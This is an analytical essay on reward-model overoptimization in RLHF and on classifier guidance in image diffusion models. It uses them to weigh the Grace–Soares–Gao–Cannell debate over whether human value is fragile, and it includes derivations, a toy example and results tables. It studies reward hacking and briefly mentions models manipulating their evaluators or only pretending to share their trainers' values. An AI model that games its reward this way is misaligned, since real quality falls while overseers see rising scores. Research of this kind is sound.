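# Reward-model overoptimization in language models as a test of the analogy with image guidance

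## The dispute over machine-made faces and the test it suggests

Developers who want a language model to give better answers usually cannot write down what makes an answer good, so they train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The answers improve at first, but after a certain point they get worse even as their scores keep rising, a failure known as reward-model overoptimization.

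The failure bears on an older argument about AI, which holds that a powerful system with slightly wrong values would produce a future worth almost nothing. In October 2022, several researchers disagreed over whether computer-generated pictures of human faces count against that argument. The pictures look like faces, although no programmer wrote down what a face is. Steering a picture generator has much in common with training a language model on a learned score, and researchers have measured how the quality of language models' output changes as the optimization gets stronger.

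The second network is a reward model. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and from many such comparisons the network learns to score any answer with a single number. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the language model, over many rounds of answering and scoring, so that its answers score higher. A cruder method, best-of-n, leaves the language model unchanged. It draws n answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest score.

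In both methods optimization starts from a prior, the learned distribution of ordinary outputs, which for a language model is simply the model before this training. The usual measure of how far the optimized model $\pi$ has moved from the prior $\pi_0$ is the KL divergence,

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = E_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right],$$

the average, over the new model's own outputs, of the logarithm of how much likelier the new model makes them than the old one did. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Keeping the best of 1,000 answers costs about 6 nats. Developers often subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward during RLHF, so that the model pays for drifting.

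Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat the failure as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models on its labels. The proxy reward is the score that training pushes up, and the gold reward is the score from the large model. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls.

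Two kinds of picture generator matter here. A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs a generator, which turns random numbers into pictures, with a discriminator, which learns to tell those pictures from real photographs. Each improves by training against the other. The website This Person Does Not Exist, which shows visitors invented faces, uses a GAN. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and makes a new one by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. Without guidance, it produces something like a random draw from its training pictures. With guidance, a classifier, which is a network that recognizes what a picture shows, nudges every step towards a label such as "face", and the guidance scale sets the size of the nudges. Below, "evaluator" means a learned scorer that someone optimizes against, which includes both classifiers and reward models.

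### The fragility argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in January 2009 that human value is fragile. The essay leans on a long series of earlier ones and does not set out its premises in order, but they come to roughly these:

1. Human values have many separate components, and the particular history of human evolution put them there.
2. Intelligence alone does not supply a missing component. A mind that lacks one has no motive to notice the gap or to fill it.
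3. A powerful optimizer brings about whatever ranks highest by the goals it has, and gives no weight to what those goals leave out.
4. For more than one component, the world that ranks highest without it is worth almost nothing by human standards.

A future must therefore inherit human values reliably and in detail to contain much of worth. Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. A mind with nearly all of human value but no dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of discovery, or of love, without caring whether anyone had discovered or loved anything. A third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky was unsure whether this is possible. People who repeat the claim often omit that Yudkowsky allowed that some components could go missing without the loss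 of everything.

One objection to the second premise is that boredom must be useful, so any successful mind would have it. Yudkowsky replies by appealing to the trade-off in AI between exploring new options and exploiting known ones. An efficient maximizer explores only as much as is useful, then repeats the best option it has found. On this view, craving novelty for its own sake is a human peculiarity.

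All three examples delete a component outright. The argument has since spread in a broader form that covers values that are only slightly wrong. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written extensively on AI risk, traces this broader form in the essay *An even deeper atheism*. He finds some support for it in Yudkowsky's own remark that if one starts mutating an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of the result falls rapidly. Carlsmith also gives the closest thing to a formal defence he knows of. A slightly wrong utility function may agree well with the right one over the familiar range of outcomes, but extreme optimization searches a far larger range, where the two may stop agreeing. If they stop agreeing completely, then knowing that an outcome is the best possible by the slightly wrong function gives us no information about its true worth, and we should expect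 it to be worth as much as a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith does not consider this airtight, since it still requires an explanation of when and why the two functions stop agreeing.

A short calculation shows how much hangs on that. Let $u$ be true value and $u'$ the slightly wrong version, and suppose that the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every possible outcome. Let $x^*$ be the best outcome by $u$ and $x'$ the best by $u'$. Then

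$$u(x') \ge u'(x') - \varepsilon \ge u'(x^*) - \varepsilon \ge u(x^*) - 2\varepsilon.$$

If an evaluator's error is at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, fully optimizing it gives a result at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the true optimum. The broad form of the fragility argument therefore requires an evaluator that is accurate where people have checked it but badly wrong elsewhere, and an optimizer that reaches the regions where it is wrong. Studying actual networks is the way to find out whether learned evaluators have such regions and whether a prior keeps the optimizer out of them.

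### Noses, nightmares and essays

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, looked for gaps in the standard argument for existential risk from AI and found one in the claim that value is fragile. Grace objects that Yudkowsky shows only that value does not survive having one of its components set to zero, which is an odd meaning of "fragile" and leaves open what smaller errors would do. Human faces could equally be called fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks normal, yet machine learning systems trained on many faces do not leave out the nose. Grace showed eight unselected generated faces, all of them ordinary, but acknowledged having once seen one made of neon green goo.

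Grace suggests that a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. In 2009, writing values down may have seemed closer to the plan for giving them to AI. A system that learns from examples makes different errors, and Grace expects these to shrink as the data grow, provided that training does not produce a system that only pretends to have the values its trainers want. Grace uses machine-made faces as a rough guide to the size of these errors, suggesting that if AI learned a person's values as well as it has learned faces, it might act on them better than that person does.

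The essay came out at the end of August. In October, a commenter on a copy posted to the discussion forum LessWrong passed on a reply from Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the institute and later his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares responded to the faces with "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Asked to explain, he granted that AI can work out what a face is, but said that when someone asks for the most face-like thing possible, the result does not look much like a human face.

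The commenter cfoster0 thought the request was confused. A machine learning researcher would naturally read it as asking for the most probable point in the generator's space of random inputs, which can be found by setting all the inputs to zero. cfoster0 posted the result of doing this with a GAN, which was a normal face. Soares probably meant taking a discriminator or classifier and searching for the picture that maximizes its "face" output. But nobody uses these models that way, so it is unclear why that picture should matter.

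Leo Gao, the lead author of the overoptimization paper, replied that the highest-scoring output matters because the fragility argument is about systems that optimize. If a system tries to make states of the world score highly on some quality, the question is what the highest-scoring state looks like, not what a likely one looks like. For example, someone who wants a very good essay has no use for the most probable one, which for a language model is a single word or, after correcting for length, the same word repeated until the model runs out of room. They need a reliable way to tell how good an essay is. Gao also distinguished face generators from utility functions, which Grace's comparison treats as alike. A face generator lets its user draw samples from a distribution, whereas a utility function scores states so that people can select for high scores. It therefore has to stay accurate under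 that selection, which Gao held is much harder to achieve than accuracy on typical cases.

The distinction is sound, and it weakens the inference from the eight faces. They are samples that nobody selected for extreme face-ness, so they cannot show how a learned notion of a face behaves under strong selection. They do show that the generator learned noses along with everything else. One commenter read Grace as claiming only that learned models do not leave out important parts in the way people once expected, however hard it may be to build a classifier that withstands an adversary.

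Jacob Cannell agreed that maximizing a discriminator by itself gives bad pictures. DeepDream, an earlier program, used this method, and its pictures are full of misplaced eyes and animal parts. The method fails because a discriminator learns only the boundaries of a category and too little about what realistic pictures are like. Modern generators such as guided diffusion models add that knowledge by combining a learned distribution of realistic pictures with a discriminator that picks out the wanted kind. They return a sample from the realistic pictures that fit the description. Likewise, to get a good essay, one should sample from the distribution of good essays. Cannell went further and held that face generators do not have Soares's problem however far one scales up their optimization.

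Gao's reply, posted three days before the overoptimization paper appeared, accepted most of this description. Gao wrote that classifier guidance does put optimization pressure on face-ness, and that distance from the prior regularizes it. The equivalent for essays is RLHF for essay quality, with a KL penalty that keeps the model near ordinary text. The two methods also share a formula, and this can be checked. Gao agreed that the prior keeps pictures realistic and that the results are nightmarish without it, but thought the prior does this by giving up quality for typicality.

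By this stage, Cannell and Gao agreed that maximizing an evaluator alone produces monsters and that a prior prevents them at ordinary settings. They still disagreed about what happens with more optimization. Cannell had written that it gives better outputs according to the objective, and that one has to contrive a scenario for it to give worse ones. Gao replied that almost the whole difficulty of alignment comes from extreme optimization of objectives that are not quite what people want, and called this a possible crux underlying everything else. Their disagreement depends on what "the objective" means. If it means the proxy reward, Cannell's statement is close to a definition of successful optimization, and Gao had no need to deny it. If it means what people wanted the proxy to capture, the statement is an empirical claim that can be tested by measuring gold reward.

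Much of the thread concerned a separate question. Several commenters objected that nobody had doubted a superintelligent system would understand human values; they feared it would not care about them. Cannell answered that in 2009 it was far from clear that a system could learn such values early enough for its makers to use them as its goal. Measurements of overoptimization cannot settle that argument, because they show only how much a learned evaluator's errors worsen the results when training does aim the system at that evaluator.

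### What the two sides should expect to see

Suppose we plot proxy reward and an independent measure of quality against optimization strength (guidance scale, KL divergence, or n). Both sides expect proxy reward to rise, but they should disagree about how the quality measure will change.

If Soares and Gao are right, quality should rise at first, because the evaluator is accurate near the prior, and then fall. A prior or a KL penalty may delay the decline, but a user who keeps demanding higher scores will still end up with bad outputs. If Cannell is right, quality should keep rising or level off as long as the prior stays in force, and should decline only under unusual conditions. Grace's argument predicts less about extreme settings because it concerns the size of errors, not how hard anyone searches. It does imply that with more training data, an evaluator's scores should track quality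 for longer.

A gap between the lines proves little by itself. Gao and colleagues work through the simplest case, which goes by the name of regressional Goodhart: the proxy is true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. When both are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected quality of an output with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is

$$\hat{x}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

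If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of every gain in score is a real gain in quality and the rest is luck. Quality therefore lags further and further behind the score, but it keeps rising. If quality declines, the cause must be something else, either less well-behaved noise or an evaluator whose accuracy changes as the outputs move away from its training data. Gao and colleagues call the latter extremal Goodhart, and Carlsmith's reconstruction of the fragility argument relies on the same mechanism.

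How far quality falls matters as well as whether it falls. If quality fell from its peak only to the level of the unoptimized model, the optimization would have been wasted effort, but if it fell below that level, the optimization would have done harm. The broad fragility argument predicts an even larger fall, because it holds that in the limit the outputs are worth no more than random ones, and a random string of characters is far worse than an ordinary answer from a language model. So a curve with a peak would support Gao's reply to Cannell, but would not by itself establish that slightly wrong values lose nearly everything.

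### Four signs of the adversarial pattern

Quality can fall for two reasons, which have different implications for the faces. The optimizer may have found quirks of its particular evaluator, as when a barely visible change to a photograph makes a classifier mislabel it. This adversarial pattern requires no intent, unlike what Gao and colleagues call adversarial Goodhart, in which the model actively manipulates its evaluator; they judged their own models too weak for that. Alternatively, the evaluator may rate the wrong qualities highly, an error that other evaluators and perhaps the human judges share. Nobody in the 2022 exchange said how to tell these two causes apart. The four signs below are working criteria for doing so, and none of the participants proposed them.

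At a minimum, the test requires the proxy score to keep rising while an independent measure of quality falls, since otherwise there is no failure to explain. The measure must also be truly independent. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models correlate substantially with one another, so a model used in place of human judges may share some of the proxy's mistakes and understate the decline that people would see.

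The bad outputs should also be atypical under the prior. A DeepDream picture is atypical because no ordinary photograph resembles it. An output is typical if its probability is in the range that the prior's own samples usually have, so it can be atypical because it is too probable, like Gao's one-word essay, or too improbable. A long, padded answer can get a high score because longer answers were usually better in the training data. Plenty of ordinary text is also long and padded, so a prior gives little protection against padding, though it protects well against failures like DeepDream's.

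The error should also be specific to one evaluator. One can check this by training a second evaluator on the same comparisons from a different random starting point, then having it score the outputs that the first scored too highly. If the second gives them low scores, the error was specific to the first, and averaging the scores of several evaluators, or taking the lowest, should help. If the second also gives them high scores, the error probably comes from the data or from something common to all networks of that type, and combining evaluators would not remove it.

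Lastly, the failure should disappear if the evaluator is hardened, meaning trained further on the outputs it overrated, now correctly labelled, or made less sensitive to small changes in its input. To test this, one can optimize again just as strongly and see whether quality still falls. New failures may replace the old ones, in which case the evaluator has an endless supply of quirks and the repair is only partial. Hardening also requires someone to label the outputs correctly, which is fairly easy for faces but much harder for the consequences of a plan. If the judges themselves prefer the padded answer, more of their labels will only train the evaluator to score it even higher, a failure much closer to Yudkowsky's missing boredom than to a monstrous face.

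## The formula that guided sampling and RLHF share

Leo Gao's claim that RLHF with a KL penalty does for essays what classifier guidance does for pictures can be checked with a few lines of algebra. If both methods worked exactly as designed, each would produce a tilted distribution, which is the prior with each output's probability multiplied by the exponential of its score, then rescaled to sum to one. But the two methods usually use different kinds of score, and their implementations depart from the formula in different ways. Both differences limit how much we can infer about essays from images of faces.

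### A price on drift

Take a single prompt, and write $\pi_0(y)$ for the prior probability of an answer $y$ and $r(y)$ for its proxy reward. RLHF with a KL penalty looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ is the price of drift, in units of reward per nat. The solution is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

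To see why, take the logarithm of this expression and rearrange it to get $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$. When we put that into $J$, the terms in $\pi_0$ cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximum. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) gives this proof for image generators, and it also holds for text. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) instead maximizes proxy reward subject to a limit on the KL divergence, and each limit that binds corresponds to some value of $\beta$. So no other distribution equally far from the prior has a higher expected proxy reward than $\pi^*$.

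Comparing two answers gets rid of $Z$:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} + \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}.$$

If answer $a$ is 1,000 times rarer than $b$ under the prior, the formula makes them equally likely when $a$'s score is higher by about $6.9\beta$. If $a$ is a million times rarer, it needs only twice that margin. The prior's protection against a bad output therefore grows only with the logarithm of the output's rarity, and a high enough score can overcome it unless the output has zero probability under the prior.

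Without the penalty, the best policy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it does not depend on any error in the reward. Even with a perfect reward function, a model that maximized it would produce a single text forever, which is not what anyone wants from a language model. (Yudkowsky's mind without boredom has the same habit.)

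### A label as a reward

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, made classifier guidance work on large and varied sets of photographs. Let $p(x)$ be the prior over pictures and $p(c|x)$ the classifier's probability that picture $x$ belongs to class $c$. With guidance scale $s$, the target is

$$p(x)\,p(c|x)^s = p(x)\,e^{s\log p(c|x)},$$

up to a constant. This is the tilted distribution again, with $r = \log p(c|x)$ and $\beta = 1/s$. A guidance scale of 10 corresponds to a KL price of 0.1, so turning up guidance and cutting the KL penalty are the same operation. Gao was right about the shared formula.

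The formula also clarifies what Gao and Jacob Cannell disagreed about. At $s=1$, Bayes' rule makes the target $p(x|c)$, the distribution of ordinary pictures that belong to class $c$, which matches Cannell's description of a sample from the realistic pictures that fit. At $s=10$, the label counts as heavily as if ten independent observers had reported it, and the target shifts towards pictures that the classifier finds especially convincing. People who use guidance do set the scale above 1. When Dhariwal and Nichol guided an unconditional model at a scale of 1, the classifier gave the images about a 50% chance of belonging to the requested class, but they did not look like it. Larger scales fixed this and brought the classifier's probabilities close to 100%. Cannell's account therefore fits plain conditioning, but guidance in practice includes some of the optimization that worried Gao.

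Korbak and colleagues interpret RLHF in the same Bayesian way, with training approximating the posterior obtained by updating the prior on the evidence $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. They see the main benefit of this view as separating the choice of a target distribution from the task of approximating it, since either can go wrong independently. Overoptimization can therefore be a fault in the target. If the evidence favors a bad answer strongly enough, a better approximation makes that answer more common.

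Their derivation requires that the reward never be positive, a condition they describe as technical. The condition is needed because $e^{r}$ has to be a probability, such as the probability that a text is inoffensive. A classifier's log-probability meets it automatically, but the output of the usual reward model does not.

### Three possible answers

Suppose a language model can give only three answers to a prompt. The ordinary answer has a prior probability of 0.9, and its proxy and gold rewards are both 0. The good answer has a prior probability of 0.0999, and both its rewards are 2. The third answer exploits an error in the reward model. It has a prior probability of 0.0001, a proxy reward of 8 and a gold reward of −5. Someone who checked the reward model on 1,000 samples from the prior would have about a 90% chance of finding no error.

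The table gives the exact tilted distribution at several values of $\beta$.

| | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Expected proxy | Expected gold | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.01% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 76.5% | 23.1% | 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| β = 1 | 46.5% | 38.1% | 15.4% | 1.99 | −0.01 | 1.33 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 99.3% | 7.96 | −4.95 | 9.11 |

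As the penalty weakens, proxy reward keeps rising, while gold reward peaks at about 0.51 near $\beta=1.4$ and then collapses. The exploit becomes more likely than the good answer once $\beta$ falls below about 0.87, where its six-point advantage in score makes up for being 999 times rarer before optimization. Every row is the best possible answer to the problem as posed, so the optimizer has not failed, even though the last row has a far lower gold reward than no optimization.

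The example shows that disaster can happen despite a prior and a KL penalty, but not that it is common, because the exploit and its score of 8 were invented for the example. Whether real outputs have scores high enough to outweigh their rarity in this way depends on the tails of the reward model's error distribution.

### Evaluators with a ceiling

If the proxy is capped at 2, the exploit scores no more than the good answer, and the expected gold reward at $\beta=0.5$ is about 1.71 instead of −4.95. More optimization then no longer does harm, and the expected gold reward rises to 1.99 as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, because the two top answers tie and keep their prior odds of 999 to 1.

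A classifier has such a cap built in because a log-probability cannot exceed zero. Suppose it gives an ordinary photograph of a dog a probability of 0.99 and wrongly gives a monstrous picture a probability of 1. At a guidance scale of 10, the monstrous picture becomes more likely relative to the photograph by a factor of only $(1/0.99)^{10}$, or about 1.1. If it was a billion times less likely under the prior, it remains almost a billion times less likely. Once ordinary dogs score close to the maximum, exact guidance can barely favor other pictures over them, and the choice among the top scorers depends on the prior. This partly explains why a strongly guided generator need not produce the picture that Nate Soares had in mind.

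The cap protects less at high guidance scales. At a scale of 1,000, the same tiny difference in probability improves the monster's odds by a factor of about 23,000. The cap also works only if good outputs score close to it, since a classifier that gave real dogs only 0.5 would let other images score much higher. A cap doesn't reduce padding either. If padded and good answers both earn the top score, and the prior produces nine padded answers for every good one, nine in ten results will be padded.

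Reward models normally have no ceiling near the scores of good answers. Developers usually fit them with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

$$\sigma(r(a)-r(b)) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}.$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, notes that these scores are unbounded and that only differences between them affect the predictions. In the example, the predicted chance of beating the ordinary answer is 88% for the good answer and 99.97% for the exploit. The exploit's probability can hardly rise further, but RLHF usually rewards the raw score, so an increase from 2 to 8 counts three times as much as an increase from 0 to 2.

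Every reward model has a maximum score over answers below a given length, because there are only finitely many such answers. Adding a constant to all the scores leaves the tilted distribution unchanged, so one could always shift the maximum to zero and satisfy Korbak and colleagues' condition. The important quantity is the gap between the maximum and the scores of answers that are actually good.

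Developers can lower the reward's ceiling. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes replacing the reward $r$ with $\log\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, the log-probability that an answer beats a chosen reference answer. This turns the reward model into a classifier for "good", whose log-probability cannot exceed zero. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses the sigmoid itself, which cannot exceed 1. With the ordinary answer as the reference, the log-sigmoid changes the three scores from 0, 2 and 8 to about −0.69, −0.13 and −0.0003. The exploit still scores highest, but it now overtakes the good answer at $\beta\approx0.018$ instead of 0.87, which requires nearly 50 times stronger optimization. A hard cap removes the problem only if it is set at the right level. If the cap in the example were 5 instead of 2, gold reward at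 $\beta=0.5$ would be about −0.01.

In image generators, the evaluator's score can lose its ceiling too. Many of them use classifier-free guidance, which *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced. The developer trains a diffusion model to work both with and without a label, and the difference between its two predictions replaces the gradient of a separate classifier. The implied evaluator is $\log\frac{p(x|c)}{p(x)}$. If both distributions were exactly right, this would equal $\log p(c|x)$ plus a constant, and the score would still have a ceiling. But as *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) points out, the ratio is a proper class probability only if the two distributions are consistent under Bayes' rule, and two learned approximations may not be.

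*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) solves a case in which the labelled model captures fine structure and the unlabelled one captures only a blur. In one dimension, the labelled distribution has two clusters, at −3 and 3, and the unlabelled one is a single bell curve centered on 0. The implied evaluator is $\log\cosh(3x)$ plus a constant, which grows without limit as $x$ moves away from 0. Tripling the guidance strength from its neutral value of 1 moves the clusters out towards −9 and 9, where neither distribution puts much probability. In a picture, this would correspond to exaggerating the features that distinguish the class.

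Some researchers also steer image generators with learned rewards. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) writes the goal as the prior times $e^{\lambda r}$, which is the RLHF formula with $\lambda = 1/\beta$. Image generators can therefore be guided by either bounded or unbounded evaluators. A calibrated classifier guiding a face generator is bounded and therefore safer, and evidence from such a generator does not carry over to a reward model whose scores can keep rising.

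### Where practice leaves the formula

The three-answer table lists every possible output to compute the tilted distribution. Practical methods all use shortcuts instead to sample from it, and the choice of shortcut affects which exploits appear.

Guidance acts on unfinished pictures. At each denoising step, the diffusion model proposes a normal distribution, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, for the next, slightly cleaner picture. Dhariwal and Nichol train a classifier on noisy pictures and move the mean by $s\,\Sigma\,\nabla\log p(c|x_t)$, a small step in the direction that most increases the classifier's log-probability for the label $c$. The label's probability for a noisy picture is an average over all the finished pictures it might become. Guidance raises that average to the power $s$, but the exact formula requires the average of the $s$-th powers. Lu shows that the two match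 only at $s=1$.

The gap can be large. One noisy picture might be equally likely to become a perfect dog or a chair, while another is certain to become something the classifier rates at 0.5. At $s=10$ the exact weights are 0.5 and about 0.001, which favors the first picture by 512 to 1. Guidance gives both a weight of about 0.001. *What does guidance do?* (2024) describes a simple Gaussian case, due to Bradley and Nakkiran, in which guidance provably does not sample from the tilted distribution. Pfrommer and colleagues also find that guidance concentrates samples around the picture that the sampler makes from zero noise, although nothing in the formula singles that picture out. That picture is roughly comparable to the all-zeros face that cfoster0 posted, and the finding suggests that heavy guidance may make samples too similar as well as too exaggerated.

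Saturation can also come too early. Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, found that an ordinary classifier often becomes nearly certain of the class while the picture still lacks fine detail. The gradient then vanishes, and the generator finishes the picture almost unguided, even at a nominally strong guidance setting.

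In another respect, guidance is more dangerous than the formula suggests, because it uses the evaluator's gradient. Ho and Salimans observe that one can interpret classifier guidance as a gradient-based adversarial attack on the classifier. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, add that standard training barely constrains those gradients, since one can alter them arbitrarily without changing the classifier's accuracy. A gradient can point towards an exploit that the prior would not produce in any practical number of samples.

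RLHF has no such pointer. In its usual form it uses only the scores of finished answers, so it can reinforce only what the model has written. In the three-answer example, a run that drew 5,000 answers from the prior would have a 61% chance of never sampling the exploit. But RLHF changes the model's weights, so once an exploit has been sampled and rewarded, it becomes more frequent, collects more reward, and can spread to other prompts. Guidance doesn't change the weights and starts each picture from the same prior. RLHF also tends to stop before it reaches the optimum, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence.

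**Best-of-n** picks the highest-scoring of n sampled answers, so only the order of the scores matters. A score of 8 gives the exploit no more advantage than a score of 2.1 would. In the example, expected gold reward is about 1.30 for the best of 10 answers, 1.93 for the best of 100, 1.33 for the best of 1,000 and −2.4 for the best of 10,000. It again rises and then falls, but its peak is almost four times as high as the tilted distribution's. The best of 100 has an expected proxy reward of 2.06 at a KL divergence of 2.3 nats. The tilted distribution at $\beta=1$ gets nearly as much proxy reward at 1.33 nats by using the exploit 15% of the time. A method that gains more proxy reward per nat can therefore be the worse choice if the reward that is easiest to gain comes from errors in the proxy.

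Limited search can reduce overoptimization even when a method uses the correct formula. Lu describes a simple method that draws $N$ outputs from the prior and picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. The method becomes exact as $N$ grows. At $\beta=0.5$, the exact distribution in the example has an expected gold reward of −4.95. With $N=100$, the method's expected gold reward is about 1.6, because 99 batches in 100 contain no exploit. Increasing $N$ would lower the expected gold reward, even with the same evaluator and $\beta$.

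## What happens to images as guidance gets stronger

As the guidance scale increases, a classifier-guided diffusion model makes clearer but less varied pictures. In published tests at scales up to 10, the pictures did not become grotesque. Image generators do fail badly when developers retrain them to score highly on a learned reward, which is much closer to what RLHF does to a language model. The realism of generated pictures therefore depends partly on how people usually steer the generators, and we can't fully explain it by saying that pictures are easier to make than essays.

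### Maximizing a score with no prior

One would look for the picture that Nate Soares asked for, the one a classifier rates as most face-like, with a method called activation maximization. It starts from random noise or a gray square, works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's score for the chosen label, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. Nothing in the procedure favors pictures that look like photographs. In 2014, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune used this method and an evolutionary search to make pictures that people could not recognize but a leading classifier labelled with near certainty.

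DeepDream, which Google engineers released in 2015, starts from a photograph and strengthens whatever patterns a chosen layer of an image classifier detects, so that eyes and dogs' heads appear in the clouds. The engineers found that pictures generated from pure noise were poor unless neighboring pixels were also made similar, which is a crude, hand-written prior. Even with this prior, their pictures of dumbbells included arms, presumably because most photographs of dumbbells show someone lifting them. Unlike meaningless static, the arms are an error that another classifier trained on the same photographs would probably make too.

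The result also depends on how the classifier was trained. Kawar and colleagues altered photographs in seven large steps to raise the probability of some other class. Much of the change looked like noise with an ordinary classifier, but more like features of the new class with an adversarially trained one. In adversarial training, the trainer alters each training picture slightly to make the classifier mislabel it, then trains the classifier to give the altered picture its correct label. Researchers say that such a classifier has perceptually aligned gradients, meaning that the pixel changes that raise its score are ones that people also see as relevant. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues described the effect in 2019, and in the same year Shibani Santurkar and colleagues generated pictures with a single adversarially trained classifier and no diffusion model or GAN. A better evaluator can therefore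 fill part of the role that Jacob Cannell assigned to the prior, although none of this shows what the highest-scoring picture would look like.

### Variety for fidelity

Classifier guidance shifts the mean $\mu$ of each denoising step by $s\Sigma g$, where $\Sigma$ is the step's covariance and $g$ is the gradient of the classifier's log-probability for the wanted label $c$. The size of the shift comes from an approximation. Over the short distance of one step, *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* treats that log-probability as a straight line:

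$$\log p(c|x) \approx \log p(c|\mu) + (x-\mu)\cdot g.$$

Multiplying the step's normal distribution by $e^{s(x-\mu)\cdot g}$ gives another normal distribution with the same covariance but a mean of $\mu + s\Sigma g$. The approximation becomes inaccurate if the gradient of the log-probability changes sharply within a single step.

Dhariwal and Nichol measured the effect on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. Precision is the share of generated pictures that resemble real photographs, and recall is the share of real photographs that the generated pictures cover, so the first measures fidelity and the second variety. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the two collections as wholes, using the features that a classifier called Inception extracts from each picture. Lower is better. If there were only one feature, with mean $m$ and standard deviation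 $\sigma$ in each collection, the formula would be

$$\mathrm{FID} = (m_1-m_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2.$$

A generator whose pictures are all excellent but too alike therefore gets a poor FID. A variant, sFID, is more sensitive to picture layout. The Inception Score rises when the Inception classifier is confident about each picture and the pictures cover many classes.

| Generator | Guidance scale | FID | sFID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
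|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | None | 26.21 | 6.35 | 39.7 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Trained without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 6.99 | 32.9 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Trained without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 10.40 | 95.4 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained with labels | None | 10.94 | 6.02 | 101.0 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trained with labels | 1 | 4.59 | 5.25 | 186.7 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Trained with labels | 10 | 9.11 | 10.93 | 283.9 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

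For the generator trained with labels, FID improves and then worsens as guidance gets stronger. The later worsening accompanies a fall in recall from 0.52 to 0.32, while precision keeps rising up to a scale of 10. Gold reward is an average over single outputs and ignores variety, so by that standard the pictures are still getting better, even though the FID curve resembles overoptimization. A tilted distribution would lose variety even with a perfect evaluator. The sFID result is the hardest to reconcile with this reading, because sFID is nearly twice as bad at a scale of 10 as with no guidance. This may reflect damaged layouts, but sFID also depends on variety, so it isn't conclusive evidence of damage.

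For the generator trained without labels, weak guidance was worse than none on every measure except recall. Stronger guidance undid most of the harm, which is the opposite of overoptimization. Dhariwal and Nichol also report raising the guidance scale tenfold without getting adversarial examples.

### Can the gradients be trusted?

All these measures rely on networks trained to recognize images, and classifier guidance follows the gradient of another such network. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans therefore asked whether classifier guidance improves FID and the Inception Score only because it is a successful attack on classifiers, including the one behind the metrics. They got a similar trade-off between the two metrics without any classifier gradients, which shows that such gains do not require an attack, though an attack may still have contributed to the gains Dhariwal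 and Nichol measured.

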